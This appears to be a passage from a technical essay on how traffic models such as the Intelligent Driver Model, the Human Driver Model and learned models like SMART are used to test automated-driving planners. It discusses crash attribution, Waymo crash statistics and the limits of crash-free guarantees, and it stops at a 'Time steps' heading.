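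To test the idea, they built the Human Driver Model, which adds four features to an existing car-following model such as the IDM. The first is a reaction time, so the acceleration depends on the gap, speed and speed difference as they were a moment earlier. Suppose the reaction time is one second, and a second ago the car was 40 metres behind another and closing at 3 m/s. The driver is still responding to a gap of 40 metres, although it has since shrunk to about 37.

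The second addition is misjudgement. The driver perceives

perceived gap = gap × exp(0.05 × w₁)

perceived speed difference = speed difference + 0.01 × gap × w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random numbers that average zero and typically have a size of about one, and the gap is in metres. At 40 metres, a typical error is 2 metres in the gap and 0.4 m/s in the speed difference. At 100 metres, it is 5 metres and 1 m/s. The random numbers drift slowly, over about 20 seconds, because human errors persist: a driver who overestimates the gap now will probably still overestimate it a second later. Drivers make no error about their own speed, which they can read from the speedometer.

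With the third addition, drivers compensate for their reaction time by extrapolating. They assume that the speed difference has stayed the same during that time, so the driver in the example subtracts 3 metres from the old gap and responds to a gap of 37 metres. They also assume that their own acceleration has stayed the same, so a driver who was travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² estimates a current speed of 24 m/s.

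The fourth addition lets drivers watch several cars ahead. The model calculates the IDM's braking term for each car and adds the results. In steady traffic with equal gaps, the second car ahead contributes a quarter as much braking as the first, and the third a ninth. Watching five cars would by itself make drivers keep gaps about 21% longer, so the model uses a smaller minimum gap and time gap to cancel this effect.

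Observations of real traffic make this fourth addition plausible. In dense traffic on German motorways, the most common time gap is 0.9 to 1 second, about as long as a typical reaction time, and some drivers follow at 0.3 seconds. At such a gap, a driver who watched only the car in front could not drive safely.

Treiber and colleagues tested the model on a platoon of 100 cars behind a leader travelling at 15.34 m/s (55 km/h). Each car kept a gap of 25.7 metres, or about 1.68 seconds. After 1,000 seconds, the leader braked gently to 14 m/s over about two seconds. They then recorded whether the disturbance died out, grew into oscillations, or caused a crash.

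When drivers watched only the car in front, the platoon remained stable for reaction times up to 0.8 seconds. Watching five cars ahead raised this limit to 1.3 seconds. Above 1.3 seconds the cars oscillated, but they crashed only when the reaction time exceeded 1.8 seconds, which is longer than the time gap between cars. Watching more than five cars made no significant difference.

A second experiment simulated jams on a 20 km single-lane road, where the flow rose to 2,100 cars an hour, slightly more than the bottleneck near the end could carry. Drivers with no reaction time who watched one car, as in the plain IDM, produced waves of slow traffic. Drivers who watched five cars produced steady congestion when they took 0.9 seconds to react and stop-and-go waves when they took 1.1 seconds. The team found the same general kinds of congestion as in earlier work with simpler models, and changing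 the size of the estimation errors made little difference. The richer model's longer waves matched data from the A9 better than the plain IDM's did. Treiber and colleagues concluded that the cancellation justifies using simple models "in many cases".

That is a reasonable conclusion about jams, but it doesn't carry over to crashes, because the effects of early and late braking can cancel out in the average flow without cancelling out in the number of crashes. Suppose half of all drivers brake half a second earlier than usual and the other half brake half a second later. The average braking time is unchanged, and the flow may hardly change either. But those who brake late will crash more, and those who brake early can't make up the difference because they had almost no crashes to begin with.

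The Human Driver Model also omits the lapses that make real driving dangerous. Every simulated driver has the same reaction time throughout and always watches the same number of cars. A real driver who glances at a phone reacts much more slowly for a few seconds, and one behind a lorry can't see five cars ahead. The platoon experiment also left out the estimation errors, and its leader slowed by less than 5 km/h. The figure of 1.8 seconds therefore isn't a safe reaction time for an emergency. The researchers report that the IDM and similar models crash when given a realistic reaction time of about one second and none of the compensating abilities.

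### One model for people and cruise control

In *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* (2006), Kesting, Treiber and colleagues used the IDM to model both human drivers and adaptive cruise control, although it resembles adaptive cruise control more closely. They justified this with the cancellation argument, citing the Human Driver Model, and distinguished people from machines only by their parameters.

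The researchers simulated a rush hour on a single-lane road with a slip road. The human drivers had a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds. The cruise-control cars had a desired gap of 1.0 second, twice the maximum acceleration and half the comfortable deceleration. When 10% of the cars had cruise control, the total delay fell by half and the longest individual delay fell by about 30%. When 30% of the cars had it, the jam disappeared.

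These gains depend heavily on the chosen time gaps. The same paper reports that the most common time gap in dense traffic on German and Dutch motorways is about 0.9 seconds, which is shorter than the gap it uses for cruise control. This doesn't refute the result, because the most common gap is not the average, but cruise control would have less room to improve traffic if the simulated people followed more closely. In their earlier paper, Treiber and colleagues had suggested a more careful comparison that models people with the Human Driver Model and cruise control with the plain IDM.

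The IDM has also served as a vehicle's automated control system. Treiber and Kesting describe a version for adaptive cruise control that reacts less violently when another car cuts in. With minor modifications, it has run in real cars on test tracks and public roads. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) tests the IDM as an automated collision-avoidance system, with its braking capped at 4.5 m/s² for realism.

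Using one equation for both human and automated drivers may do little harm in a study of jams. It is harder to defend in a planner test, because an automated car surrounded by plain IDM traffic is driving among something close to well-behaved cruise-control systems.

### Working out who caused a collision

Developers of planner tests want crash-free traffic for a different reason. If a background car can't react and runs into the ego vehicle, they learn little about the planner from the collision. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) gives this as a reason for using the IDM in nuPlan. Each background car starts with its recorded position and speed but can then respond to the ego vehicle, so there are fewer "false collisions" and scenarios run for longer.

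The nuPlan benchmark averages a planner's marks for progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and distance from danger, then multiplies the average by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on its at-fault collisions. A single crash wrongly blamed on the planner can therefore reduce its score for a whole scenario to zero.

To measure how much reactive traffic helps in AETHER, Li and colleagues ran 656 episodes twice, once with pure log replay and once with AETHER's combination of recorded paths and IDM braking. Misleading collisions, those that were not the planner's fault, fell from 195 to 9. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

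This is good evidence for the attribution argument, but it shows only that the traffic avoids hitting the ego vehicle, not that it does so as people would. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their traffic matches real driving. When they replaced it with a few plain IDM cars, one planner's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59, although this also thinned the traffic. In nuPlan, only the vehicles react. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists from the recording because they find the behaviour of these road users uncooperative and hard to model, so false collisions with pedestrians and cyclists remain possible.

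A collision count also misses reckless merges when an IDM car brakes in time to avoid a crash. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, instead marked a situation as unsafe whenever any vehicle, automated or not, had to brake hard. Their automated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within a set distance, among cars that followed the IDM and MOBIL. They chose these collision-free models because they could find no suitable model of how human drivers interact just before a crash.

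This measure could still separate good planners from bad ones in crash-free traffic. A planner that inferred how aggressive the other drivers were typically had half as many unsafe situations as simpler planners, or succeeded 50% more often. But hard braking is only a proxy for risk. Sunberg and Kochenderfer added small random variations to the drivers' accelerations, then scaled them down wherever they might cause hard braking or make a crash unavoidable. Their experiment can rank planners by how often they force others to brake, but it can't show how often a tired or distracted driver would have failed to brake.

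Testers can also make the traffic more demanding by changing the models' parameters. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used IDM and MOBIL cars on a three-lane motorway and drew their parameters from an aggressive range so that the cars would follow closely and change lanes abruptly. This gives the planner more difficult situations to handle, though it doesn't make the other drivers inattentive.

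### Speed and repeatability

The plain IDM contains no randomness, so the traffic is identical whenever a planner repeats the same actions from the same starting point. If a developer changes the planner and the result differs, the developer knows that the change caused it. The model also needs little computing power. In 2000, Treiber and colleagues could simulate about 100,000 cars in real time on an ordinary workstation with a 433 MHz processor.

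Speed is a weaker argument for crash-free models than it used to be. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that the MetaDrive simulator runs at more than 1,000 frames a second, and that GPUDrive, which uses graphics processors and supports both learned and rule-based drivers, runs at more than a million steps a second.

Rule-based traffic still has an advantage in long simulations. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared SUMO's rule-based traffic with learned models, using scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and converted for SUMO. SUMO needed fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with up to 10 million for the leading learned model. Over 60 seconds, SUMO's cars stayed on the road and rarely collided. The learned models were less stable because each small error put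 the cars in a slightly less familiar situation, where the next error was likely to be larger.

Liang's result supports rule-based traffic in general more than the IDM in particular, since SUMO also offers other car-following rules. The comparison also favors rules designed to prevent collisions, because a low collision rate counts as a success. Over eight seconds, SUMO scored 0.653 on a combined measure of realism, and Liang describes the choice between the two approaches as a trade-off between realism and efficiency.

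Repeatability is useful only if the traffic is a fair test. A planner can do well because it suits one driving rule, and repeating the test will not expose this. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites work in which testing in IDM traffic overestimated planners' performance. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), most existing benchmarks offer only one kind of reactive traffic. Its own benchmark keeps the IDM but also tests each planner among learned drivers with aggressive, normal and cautious styles, and among a mix of all three.

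## The case for drivers that err or are learned from recordings

A planner's score is easier to interpret when simulated drivers never cause crashes, but on real roads other drivers cause most of the crashes that automated cars have. Some critics of crash-free traffic therefore want simulated drivers that sometimes make mistakes. Others object more to the hand-written rules behind the simulated drivers than to their perfect safety, and want drivers learned from recordings of real traffic.

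### A crash rate in two parts

An automated car's crash rate is a sum:

crash rate = crashes it starts + (dangerous mistakes by others × share it fails to avoid)

Suppose an automated car causes 0.2 crashes per million miles, and over the same distance the drivers around it make ten dangerous mistakes, each of which will end in a crash unless the car reacts. If the car fails to avoid one in ten of those crashes, its total rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles. A second car that also causes 0.2 but fails to avoid three in ten has a rate of 3.2. Among simulated drivers who never make dangerous mistakes, both cars have a rate of 0.2.

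In crash-free traffic, the second part is zero whatever the planner does, so the simulation never tests defensive driving. A planner that pauses at a green light in case someone runs the red gains nothing and may lose marks for slow progress. Benchmarks that penalise only at-fault collisions, such as nuPlan, also leave the second part out of the score, so adding careless drivers to nuPlan would not be enough to reward a defensive planner.

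In real traffic, the second part is the larger one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in four US cities between 2021 and 2024. About half of all human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same places.

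Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to five more. By that count, Waymo's cars started at most 0.2 crashes per million miles, and other road users started most of the remaining 1.08. A simulation with flawless background drivers would leave out about five-sixths of these crashes.

Other companies' vehicles show a similar pattern. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The other vehicle ran into the automated one in 97% of rear-end crashes and 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The next most common type of crash was another vehicle reversing into the automated one. Many of the sideswipes happened while a driverless car was stationary (43%) or picking up a passenger (24%).

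*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often automated vehicles were the striking and the struck vehicle in rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. They hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two counts are equal, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

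Automated cars might help cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. In Wiacek's data, only 9% of the driverless vehicles hit from behind were slowing down at the time and 78% had stopped, but the 78% would include any car that had just stopped suddenly.

Figures that Waymo publishes for 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 give an idea of how many crashes a car can avoid when others make mistakes. The table covers crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault:

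| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Vehicles making sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

When two human drivers collide, each is on average equally likely to have started the crash. A car that never started a crash, but avoided other people's mistakes no better than a human driver, would have about half as many two-vehicle crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by almost exactly half, as expected of a car that rarely hits the vehicle ahead but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Intersection crashes fell by 96%, so Waymo's cars probably also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would have started there. This reasoning is rough, since Waymo's cars may drive at different hours from other people. Still,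 it suggests that much of their safety at intersections comes from defensive driving, which crash-free traffic can't test.

Some crashes caused by other vehicles are no help in judging a planner. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in Understanding AI, covers 45 serious crashes over six months of 2025. In one, a pickup truck came loose while being towed, rolled backwards and hit a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light. The Waymo car was stationary in 24 of the 45 crashes, and another vehicle hit it from behind in seven more. Simulating many such crashes would add about the same number to every planner's crash total. Simulated drivers that make mistakes are more useful at junctions and in merges, where a planner has time to act.

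The blame figures also depend on reports written by the operators. Jang used a language model to work out from the narratives in these reports who hit whom. The recorded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the contact areas for the ratio of 0.12. Teoh and colleagues relied on the narratives, though they read them personally and at least two of the three had to agree. The share of crashes that Waymo's cars start could be higher than their figures suggest.

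### What the "human error" percentages measure

NHTSA investigators examined 5,470 crashes over two and a half years and gave each a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases. This is the source of the familiar statistic that human error causes 94% of crashes, which seems to strengthen the case for simulating drivers that err. But Streetsblog (2020) quotes the agency's warning that the critical reason is "often the last failure in the causal chain" and establishes neither the cause nor the fault.

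Suppose a driver glances at a phone on an unlit road, misses a stop sign hidden by a tree and crashes. The critical reason is the driver's inattention, although better lighting or a visible sign might also have prevented it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, makes this objection in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Her investigators also consider the vehicle, the road and the regulator.

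Similar percentages have similar limits. Stanford CIS (2013) traces a figure of 93% to an earlier report on the same survey. That report doesn't state the figure, but readers can calculate it from the totals. Visual Expert traces another, 92.6%, to a 1979 study of accidents to which driver error contributed, which is a weaker condition than causing them.

The second part of the sum requires knowing how often drivers err and how often someone else prevents the crash. Neither can be calculated from these percentages, because they leave out the mistakes that ended harmlessly and the miles that people drove.

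About 41% of the driver-related critical reasons were recognition errors, such as inattention and distraction, according to NHTSA's report as quoted by Injury Relief, a law firm's blog. The IDM can't make such errors because its inputs are exact.

### A driver who weighs speed against risk

*From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber, 2014), co-written by one of the IDM's creators, Treiber, presents a car-following model with no built-in safety constraint. Its drivers weigh the speed they would gain from accelerating against the chance of hitting the car ahead. The model bases this trade-off on *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their present situation and feel losses more strongly than gains.

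Each possible acceleration a receives a score:

score(a) = value of the speed change − w × perceived chance of a crash

The weight w represents how much the driver fears a crash, and its standard value is 100,000. With the other standard settings, accelerating at 1 m/s² has a value of 1.07 to the driver, and braking at 1 m/s² has a value of −2.86. Accelerating at 2 m/s² has a value of only 1.20, because each further increase in acceleration adds less value.

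To estimate the chance of a crash, drivers imagine keeping the same acceleration for five seconds while the car ahead holds its speed. They know that speed only approximately, with a typical error of 8%. The perceived chance is then

Φ[(Δv + aτ/2 − (s − s₀)/τ) / (αv)]

Here τ is the five seconds, α is the 8% and s₀ is a minimum gap of 3 metres. As in the IDM, v is the driver's speed, s is the gap and Δv is the speed at which the car is closing it. The term Δv + aτ/2 is the average closing speed over the five seconds, and (s − s₀)/τ is the closing speed that would reduce the gap to s₀ in that time. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the difference between them into a probability.

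Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s with 40 metres between them. The follower's options include the following:

| Acceleration | Value of speed change | Perceived chance of a crash | Crash penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 m/s² | 1.07 | 0.7% | 714 | −713 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 10.8 | −10.8 |
| −0.6 m/s² | −1.78 | 0.0004% | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| −1 m/s² | −2.86 | 0.00004% | 0.04 | −2.9 |

Braking gently at about 0.6 m/s² gives the best score, so the driver drops back until the gap is about 47.5 metres. A driver with a crash weight of 100 would settle at about 27 metres. The program draws the acceleration at random, favouring options with high scores, so drivers don't always choose the best one, and a driver's deviation from it lasts about 20 seconds.

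Hamdar and Mahmassani fitted the model to recordings of individual drivers in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The fitted reaction times ranged from 0 to 3.2 seconds. When they gave every driver the same typical values, the average error in speed was about 30%. The fitted averages were almost the same as the search's starting values. The crash weight, for example, started at 100,000 and averaged about 97,000 after fitting. This suggests that recordings of ordinary driving reveal little about how much people fear a crash.

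They then simulated a 10 km two-lane motorway on which a vehicle braked abruptly. Lowering every driver's crash weight, even to 0.5, caused no crashes. Slow reactions did cause crashes, especially when reaction times differed between drivers. There were no crashes when every driver took two seconds to react, but 249 when reaction times varied around an average of two seconds. A uniform reaction time of five seconds caused 27.

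The model therefore shows that crashes can arise without being scripted, but its account of risk-taking explains few of them. Hamdar and Mahmassani gave crash counts, not rates per mile, and left the comparison with real crashes to future work. Combining MOBIL with a model that can crash, as they did in some simulations, also removes MOBIL's safety guarantee.

Even a model with the right crash rate would be slow to use. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles. Testers would have to simulate very long distances, or make mistakes artificially common and correct the results for the higher rate.

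### How a learned traffic model works

A learned traffic model is a neural network that moves vehicles as people did in similar recorded situations, so its designers don't need a theory of how drivers weigh risk. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts the next half-second of movement from what came before, as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

They first cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouped similar ones into a fixed vocabulary of short movements, called *motion tokens*. One token might be driving straight at 10 m/s, and another drifting left while slowing down. A recorded drive then becomes a sequence of tokens, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. They also divided the roads on the map into pieces at most five metres long.

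During training, the network receives a vehicle's previous tokens and the pieces of road and other road users within 50 metres. It assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the movement the driver made. The penalty is 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total penalty.

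In a simulation, the program picks a token for each vehicle according to these probabilities, moves all the vehicles forward by half a second and repeats. When the automated car in the earlier example merges in front of the van, the network might assign a 60% probability to the van slowing down, 30% to it starting to move over and 10% to it holding its speed. Repeated runs with the learned model would test the planner against all three responses, whereas an IDM van would respond the same way every time.

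Learned models can also produce movements that a rule tied to a lane does not. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a car in a car park steers around a stationary vehicle. An IDM car on a fixed path would wait behind it, and MOBIL could move the car over only if there were another lane. In another example, traffic makes a wide U-turn near a ramp.

Drivers also communicate through small sideways movements. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who edges towards the next lane to persuade the car behind in that lane to yield. In the basic IDM, a car responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it ignores the edging car until the simulator counts that car as being in the lane. Edging over would therefore not help a planner in the simulation, although it might on a real road. A learned model can pick up such responses if they occur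 often enough in the recordings, but the paper does not test whether existing models have done so.

The range of movements a simulated driver can make also limits which crashes a simulation can reproduce. An IDM car never reverses, so even an error-prone version could not reproduce the third most common type of crash in Wiacek's data, in which another vehicle backs into the ego vehicle.

### Scoring realism

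People respond differently to the same situation, so a recording shows only one of the things a driver might reasonably have done. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for learned traffic models, therefore has entrants simulate each recorded scene many times. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the spread of simulated behaviour. For example, if the recorded car slowed to 8 m/s, a model scores well on speed if the car slows to about 8 m/s in most of its simulations, and badly if the car continues at 15 m/s in all of them.

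The contest groups its measures into movement, interaction with other road users, and position relative to the road. The largest version of SMART scored 0.48 on movement, 0.81 on interaction and 0.86 on position, for a combined score of 0.76. A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the driving is unrealistic, because even a perfect model would spread its probability over many things a driver might plausibly do.

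Scores from different years are not comparable because the organisers have changed the formula. A smaller version of SMART scored 0.66 under the 2023 rules and 0.76 under the 2024 rules. The 0.653 that Liang reported for SUMO's rule-based traffic can therefore be compared with SMART's 0.76 only if both were scored under the same rules.

A high score is also weak evidence that a model's crash rate is realistic. The scenes last eight seconds, and hardly any recorded driver crashes in them. A model whose drivers never crash therefore loses almost no points on collisions, even though its crash rate would be wrong over a million miles.

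### Replies to the learned-driver case

Learned drivers do crash, but often in ways that people don't. Wu and colleagues warn that small prediction errors can accumulate until cars collide or leave the road. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct token with a slightly wrong one, so the network had to continue from the displaced position. This helps the network recover from its own errors but doesn't guarantee recovery.

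Stronger remedies also have drawbacks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *ForSim* that adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the simulated driver for good outcomes, makes driving more robust but often less realistic, because a suitable reward is hard to design. Always choosing the most probable movement makes the drivers lose their variety. The *ForSim* method simulates several possible paths for each car, lets the surrounding traffic respond at every step and uses the results to improve the driver. Chen and colleagues report that it improved safety without making the driving less realistic.

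All these remedies treat collisions as faults to remove. That makes sense when a car drifts off the road because of a prediction error, but training a driver model to avoid every collision also removes the human mistakes that the first group of critics wants to simulate. To keep those mistakes, a developer would need a way to tell them from the artificial ones.

Learned drivers are also harder to inspect. When an IDM car brakes at 3 m/s², a tester can trace the braking to one equation with six parameters and make the driver more timid by changing one or two of them. The smaller version of SMART has 7 million parameters, none of which represents a desired gap or a comfortable braking rate. If a planner does badly in learned traffic, the tester must also find out whether the traffic behaved plausibly.

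A learned model may fail in places unlike those in its training data, though SMART did fairly well in one test of this. Wu and colleagues trained a version only on nuPlan's recordings and tested it on Waymo's, which cover different areas. Its combined score was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the version of the same size trained on Waymo's data. But its closest simulated path was on average 2.6 metres from the recorded one, versus 1.4 metres for the Waymo-trained version.

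Crashes are scarce in recordings, and this is a harder problem because better training methods can't supply missing examples. SMART's largest training set contains a billion half-second tokens, or about 139,000 hours of movement. If all of it came from cars travelling at 25 mph and crashing at the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, it would include about 14 police-reported crashes. Slower or parked road users would reduce that number. Fourteen examples would be too few for a model to learn the many ways people crash, let alone how often each one happens.

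## Whether the models really never crash

The Intelligent Driver Model was known for never crashing long before anyone proved it. In 2000, Treiber and colleagues credited this to the model's self-correcting braking rule. In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) proved that the gap to the car ahead stays above zero, but they also found starting positions from which the model gives absurd results. Their proof applies to an idealised car with unlimited brakes, and simulators usually modify that car in ways that make crashes possible.

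### The guaranteed gap

The theorem is about one car following another in a single lane. It assumes that the follower starts behind the leader with some space between them and that the leader never moves backwards. The follower must also accelerate and brake exactly as the IDM equation prescribes, at every instant and however hard the braking. The gap then never falls below

smallest gap = (A − √(A² − 4aKs₀²)) / (2K)

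with

K = a + m

A = D²/2 + KG + as₀²/G

Here G is the starting gap, D is the difference between the cars' starting speeds, and m is the hardest braking the leader does. As before, a is the follower's maximum acceleration and s₀ is its minimum gap.

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, 10 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². With a = 1 m/s² and s₀ = 2 metres, K is 9 and A is 90.4. The square root is 89.6, so the guaranteed gap is 0.8/18, or about 4 centimetres.

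The proof works because the braking term grows without limit as the gap closes:

- While the gap is shrinking, the follower is moving at least as fast as the leader, so its desired gap is at least s₀. The braking term is therefore at least as₀²/s², where s is the current gap.
- The leader brakes at m or less, and the follower's urge to accelerate is never more than a. Together they can speed up the closing of the gap by at most K, while the braking term slows it by at least as₀²/s².
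- Adding up these effects over time gives a limit on the closing speed: half its square is at most A − Ks − as₀²/s.
- As s approaches zero, the last term makes this limit negative. A squared speed can't be negative, so the gap must stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

A ball rolling up a hill that gets steeper without limit likewise stops before it reaches the top, however fast it starts.

Four centimetres is far less than an IDM car would leave. The proof keeps only the s₀ part of the desired gap and drops the speed-dependent parts, which cause most of the braking. If both cars in the example start at 20 m/s and the follower has the textbook's motorway values, then under the full equation the follower stops about 1.8 metres behind the leader, after braking at up to 7 m/s². The formula also guarantees a smaller gap when the cars start farther apart, about 2 centimetres for a starting gap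 of 20 metres. The theorem shows that the gap stays positive but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Cars that start too close

The bound holds only for as long as the equations have a solution, and sometimes they stop having one. The trouble begins when a stationary car has a gap smaller than s₀ and starts to reverse. Its acceleration is then

a × (1 − (s₀/s)²)

With a = 1 m/s² and s₀ = 2 metres, a car 1.5 metres behind another starts to reverse with an acceleration of 0.8 m/s². At a gap of 1 metre, the initial backward acceleration is 3 m/s².

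The car's backward speed can then grow without limit. The free-road term raises the ratio of speed to desired speed to the fourth power, which removes the minus sign from a backward speed. The equation therefore brakes a car that is reversing very fast as if it were going forward too fast, which makes it reverse even faster. In one of Albeaik and colleagues' examples, a car that starts 1 metre behind its leader reaches an infinite backward speed after about 1.06 seconds. That car's desired speed was only 1 m/s, but they also proved that the same thing happens with a wide range of other values if the starting gap is small enough.

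A reversing car also undermines the guarantee for the car behind it, since the theorem assumes that the leader never moves backwards.

These starting positions can come up often in a simulation with lane changes and slip roads, and MOBIL can create them. Suppose a car moving into a stationary queue would leave a gap of 0.9 metres to the stopped car behind it. With the textbook values, the IDM gives the stopped car an acceleration of −3.9 m/s². This is just within the usual safe limit of 4 m/s², so the move meets MOBIL's safety criterion, and the stopped car then starts to reverse.

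A milder version of the problem occurs at ordinary stops. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* finds that when an IDM car pulls up behind a stationary one, its speed oscillates around zero before settling, so the car briefly rolls backwards. By the same analysis, the car avoids this only if its desired time gap T is at least √(2s₀/a). With the textbook values of s₀ and a, this minimum is 2 seconds, twice the textbook value of T. Real drivers don't stop this way, although a car that rolls back a few centimetres in a queue with two-metre gaps is unlikely to hit anything.

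Albeaik and colleagues also state a condition that is supposed to rule out negative speeds. Two stationary cars satisfy this condition at any distance, including the distances in Albeaik and colleagues' own counterexamples, so it can't be sufficient as printed. The proof of the smallest gap does not depend on this condition.

### Repairs and their side effects

Treiber and Kesting's textbook lists "no backwards movement" at small gaps among the requirements for a complete car-following model, but the bare IDM equation does not meet it. Programmers usually add a correction to the code. Albeaik and colleagues object that the simulation then no longer follows the model whose properties people have studied, and they analyse four corrections as models in their own right:

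| Repair | What changes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore negative speeds | The car stands still while its calculated speed is negative | The car sets off late, because the calculated speed must first climb back to zero |
| Ignore negative speeds and cap the braking | The car also never brakes harder than a set rate | The car can drive through the one ahead |
| Fade out the braking | The braking term shrinks to zero as the car comes to a halt | The car never reverses, but the proof of a minimum gap requires a leader that keeps moving |
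| Switch off the acceleration | A stationary car with a gap below s₀ stays where it is | The car never reverses, and the original minimum gap still holds |

The third repair needs a moving leader because a nearly stationary car always tends to move forward slightly once the braking term has faded. If the term fades below 0.1 m/s, as in Albeaik and colleagues' examples, a car waiting 2 metres behind a stopped one would creep to within about half a metre of it in a minute. The fourth repair is the simplest and keeps the guarantee, so it is the best choice for a simulator that only needs to stop its cars from reversing.

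Other researchers have also changed the braking term, sometimes with worse results. Yao and Luo (2026), in *SEIDM*, compared several versions in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on a two-lane motorway with 40 cars per lane. A version meant to soften emergency braking made the desired gap so long that only the cars at the front kept moving. With another, meant to prevent reversing and accidents, cars settled at gaps of 196 metres, compared with 103 metres under the original IDM, and the road carried about half as much traffic as it did under the original.

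Yao and Luo's own version, SEIDM, multiplies the braking term by a risk factor raised to the power 0.6. The risk factor is roughly the larger of two ratios: the desired time gap divided by the actual one, and 2.7 seconds divided by the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). The car brakes less than an IDM car when the factor is below 1 and more when it is above 1. Gaps settled at 84 metres, and the road carried 23% more traffic than with the IDM.

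In the emergency test, the leader braked suddenly from 95 km/h and the follower had a reaction time of one second. Neither model crashed. The IDM car's gap shrank from 102.7 metres to 18.0, and the SEIDM car's from 83.6 to 17.5. Ten cars in a row also avoided colliding. The test was an easy one, so these results are weak evidence against the finding by Treiber and colleagues that the IDM crashes with a reaction time of about one second. At 95 km/h, 102.7 metres is a time gap of 3.9 seconds. The cars kept so far apart because they were travelling close to their desired speed of 100 km/h, where the IDM's equilibrium gap becomes very long. The leader also seems to have slowed down without stopping, since the final gap of 18 metres is about what the IDM keeps at 36 km/h. Yao and Luo's mathematical analysis shows that SEIDM limits a car's speed, but does not prove that the gap stays positive.

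### Brakes with a limit

The most important exception to the guarantee comes from physics. Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. The car needs to brake at

30² / (2 × 40) = 11.25 m/s²

to stop in time. With the motorway values, its desired gap is about 399 metres, almost ten times the actual gap. Squaring that ratio gives a braking rate of about 100 m/s², or ten times the acceleration due to gravity. A simulated car that can brake this hard stops well short of the obstacle, as the theorem promises.

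No real car can do so. If the program limits braking to 8 m/s², the car brakes at the limit all the way and still hits the obstacle at

√(30² − 2 × 8 × 40) = 16.1 m/s

or 58 km/h, about 1.7 seconds after the obstacle appears. At this braking rate it would have needed 56 metres to stop. A car that was travelling at 25 m/s would have stopped just in time.

The simulator's developer therefore has to choose between physically impossible braking and cars that can crash. Albeaik and colleagues illustrate the second option with a car that can brake at only 1 m/s². It approaches a stationary car at 5 m/s from 1.5 metres away and passes straight through it. The program may not register this as a collision unless it checks separately for overlaps. They note that widely used simulators such as SUMO and Aimsun cut off extreme values.

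The same trade-off arises in other models. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* proves that a simpler model by Gordon Newell is crash-free, but the proof allows braking of up to 18.75 m/s² in the paper's example. When braking was capped at a comfortable rate, a car approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s ended up more than 200 metres past the stationary car's rear. Preventing this would have required a cap of about 9.4 m/s², close to the maximum braking possible on a dry road.

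Kesting and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that simulated collisions happen "due to instable models and for kinematic reasons", and wrote that they have no power to explain or predict real ones. That is fair for the obstacle example. The obstacle appeared so suddenly that a perfectly attentive human would have crashed too, so we learn nothing about the driver from the collision. In a planner test, however, the obstacle may be the ego vehicle cutting in. The collision is then useful evidence that the planner left too little room, and a simulator that allowed unlimited braking would hide that evidence.

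### Time steps

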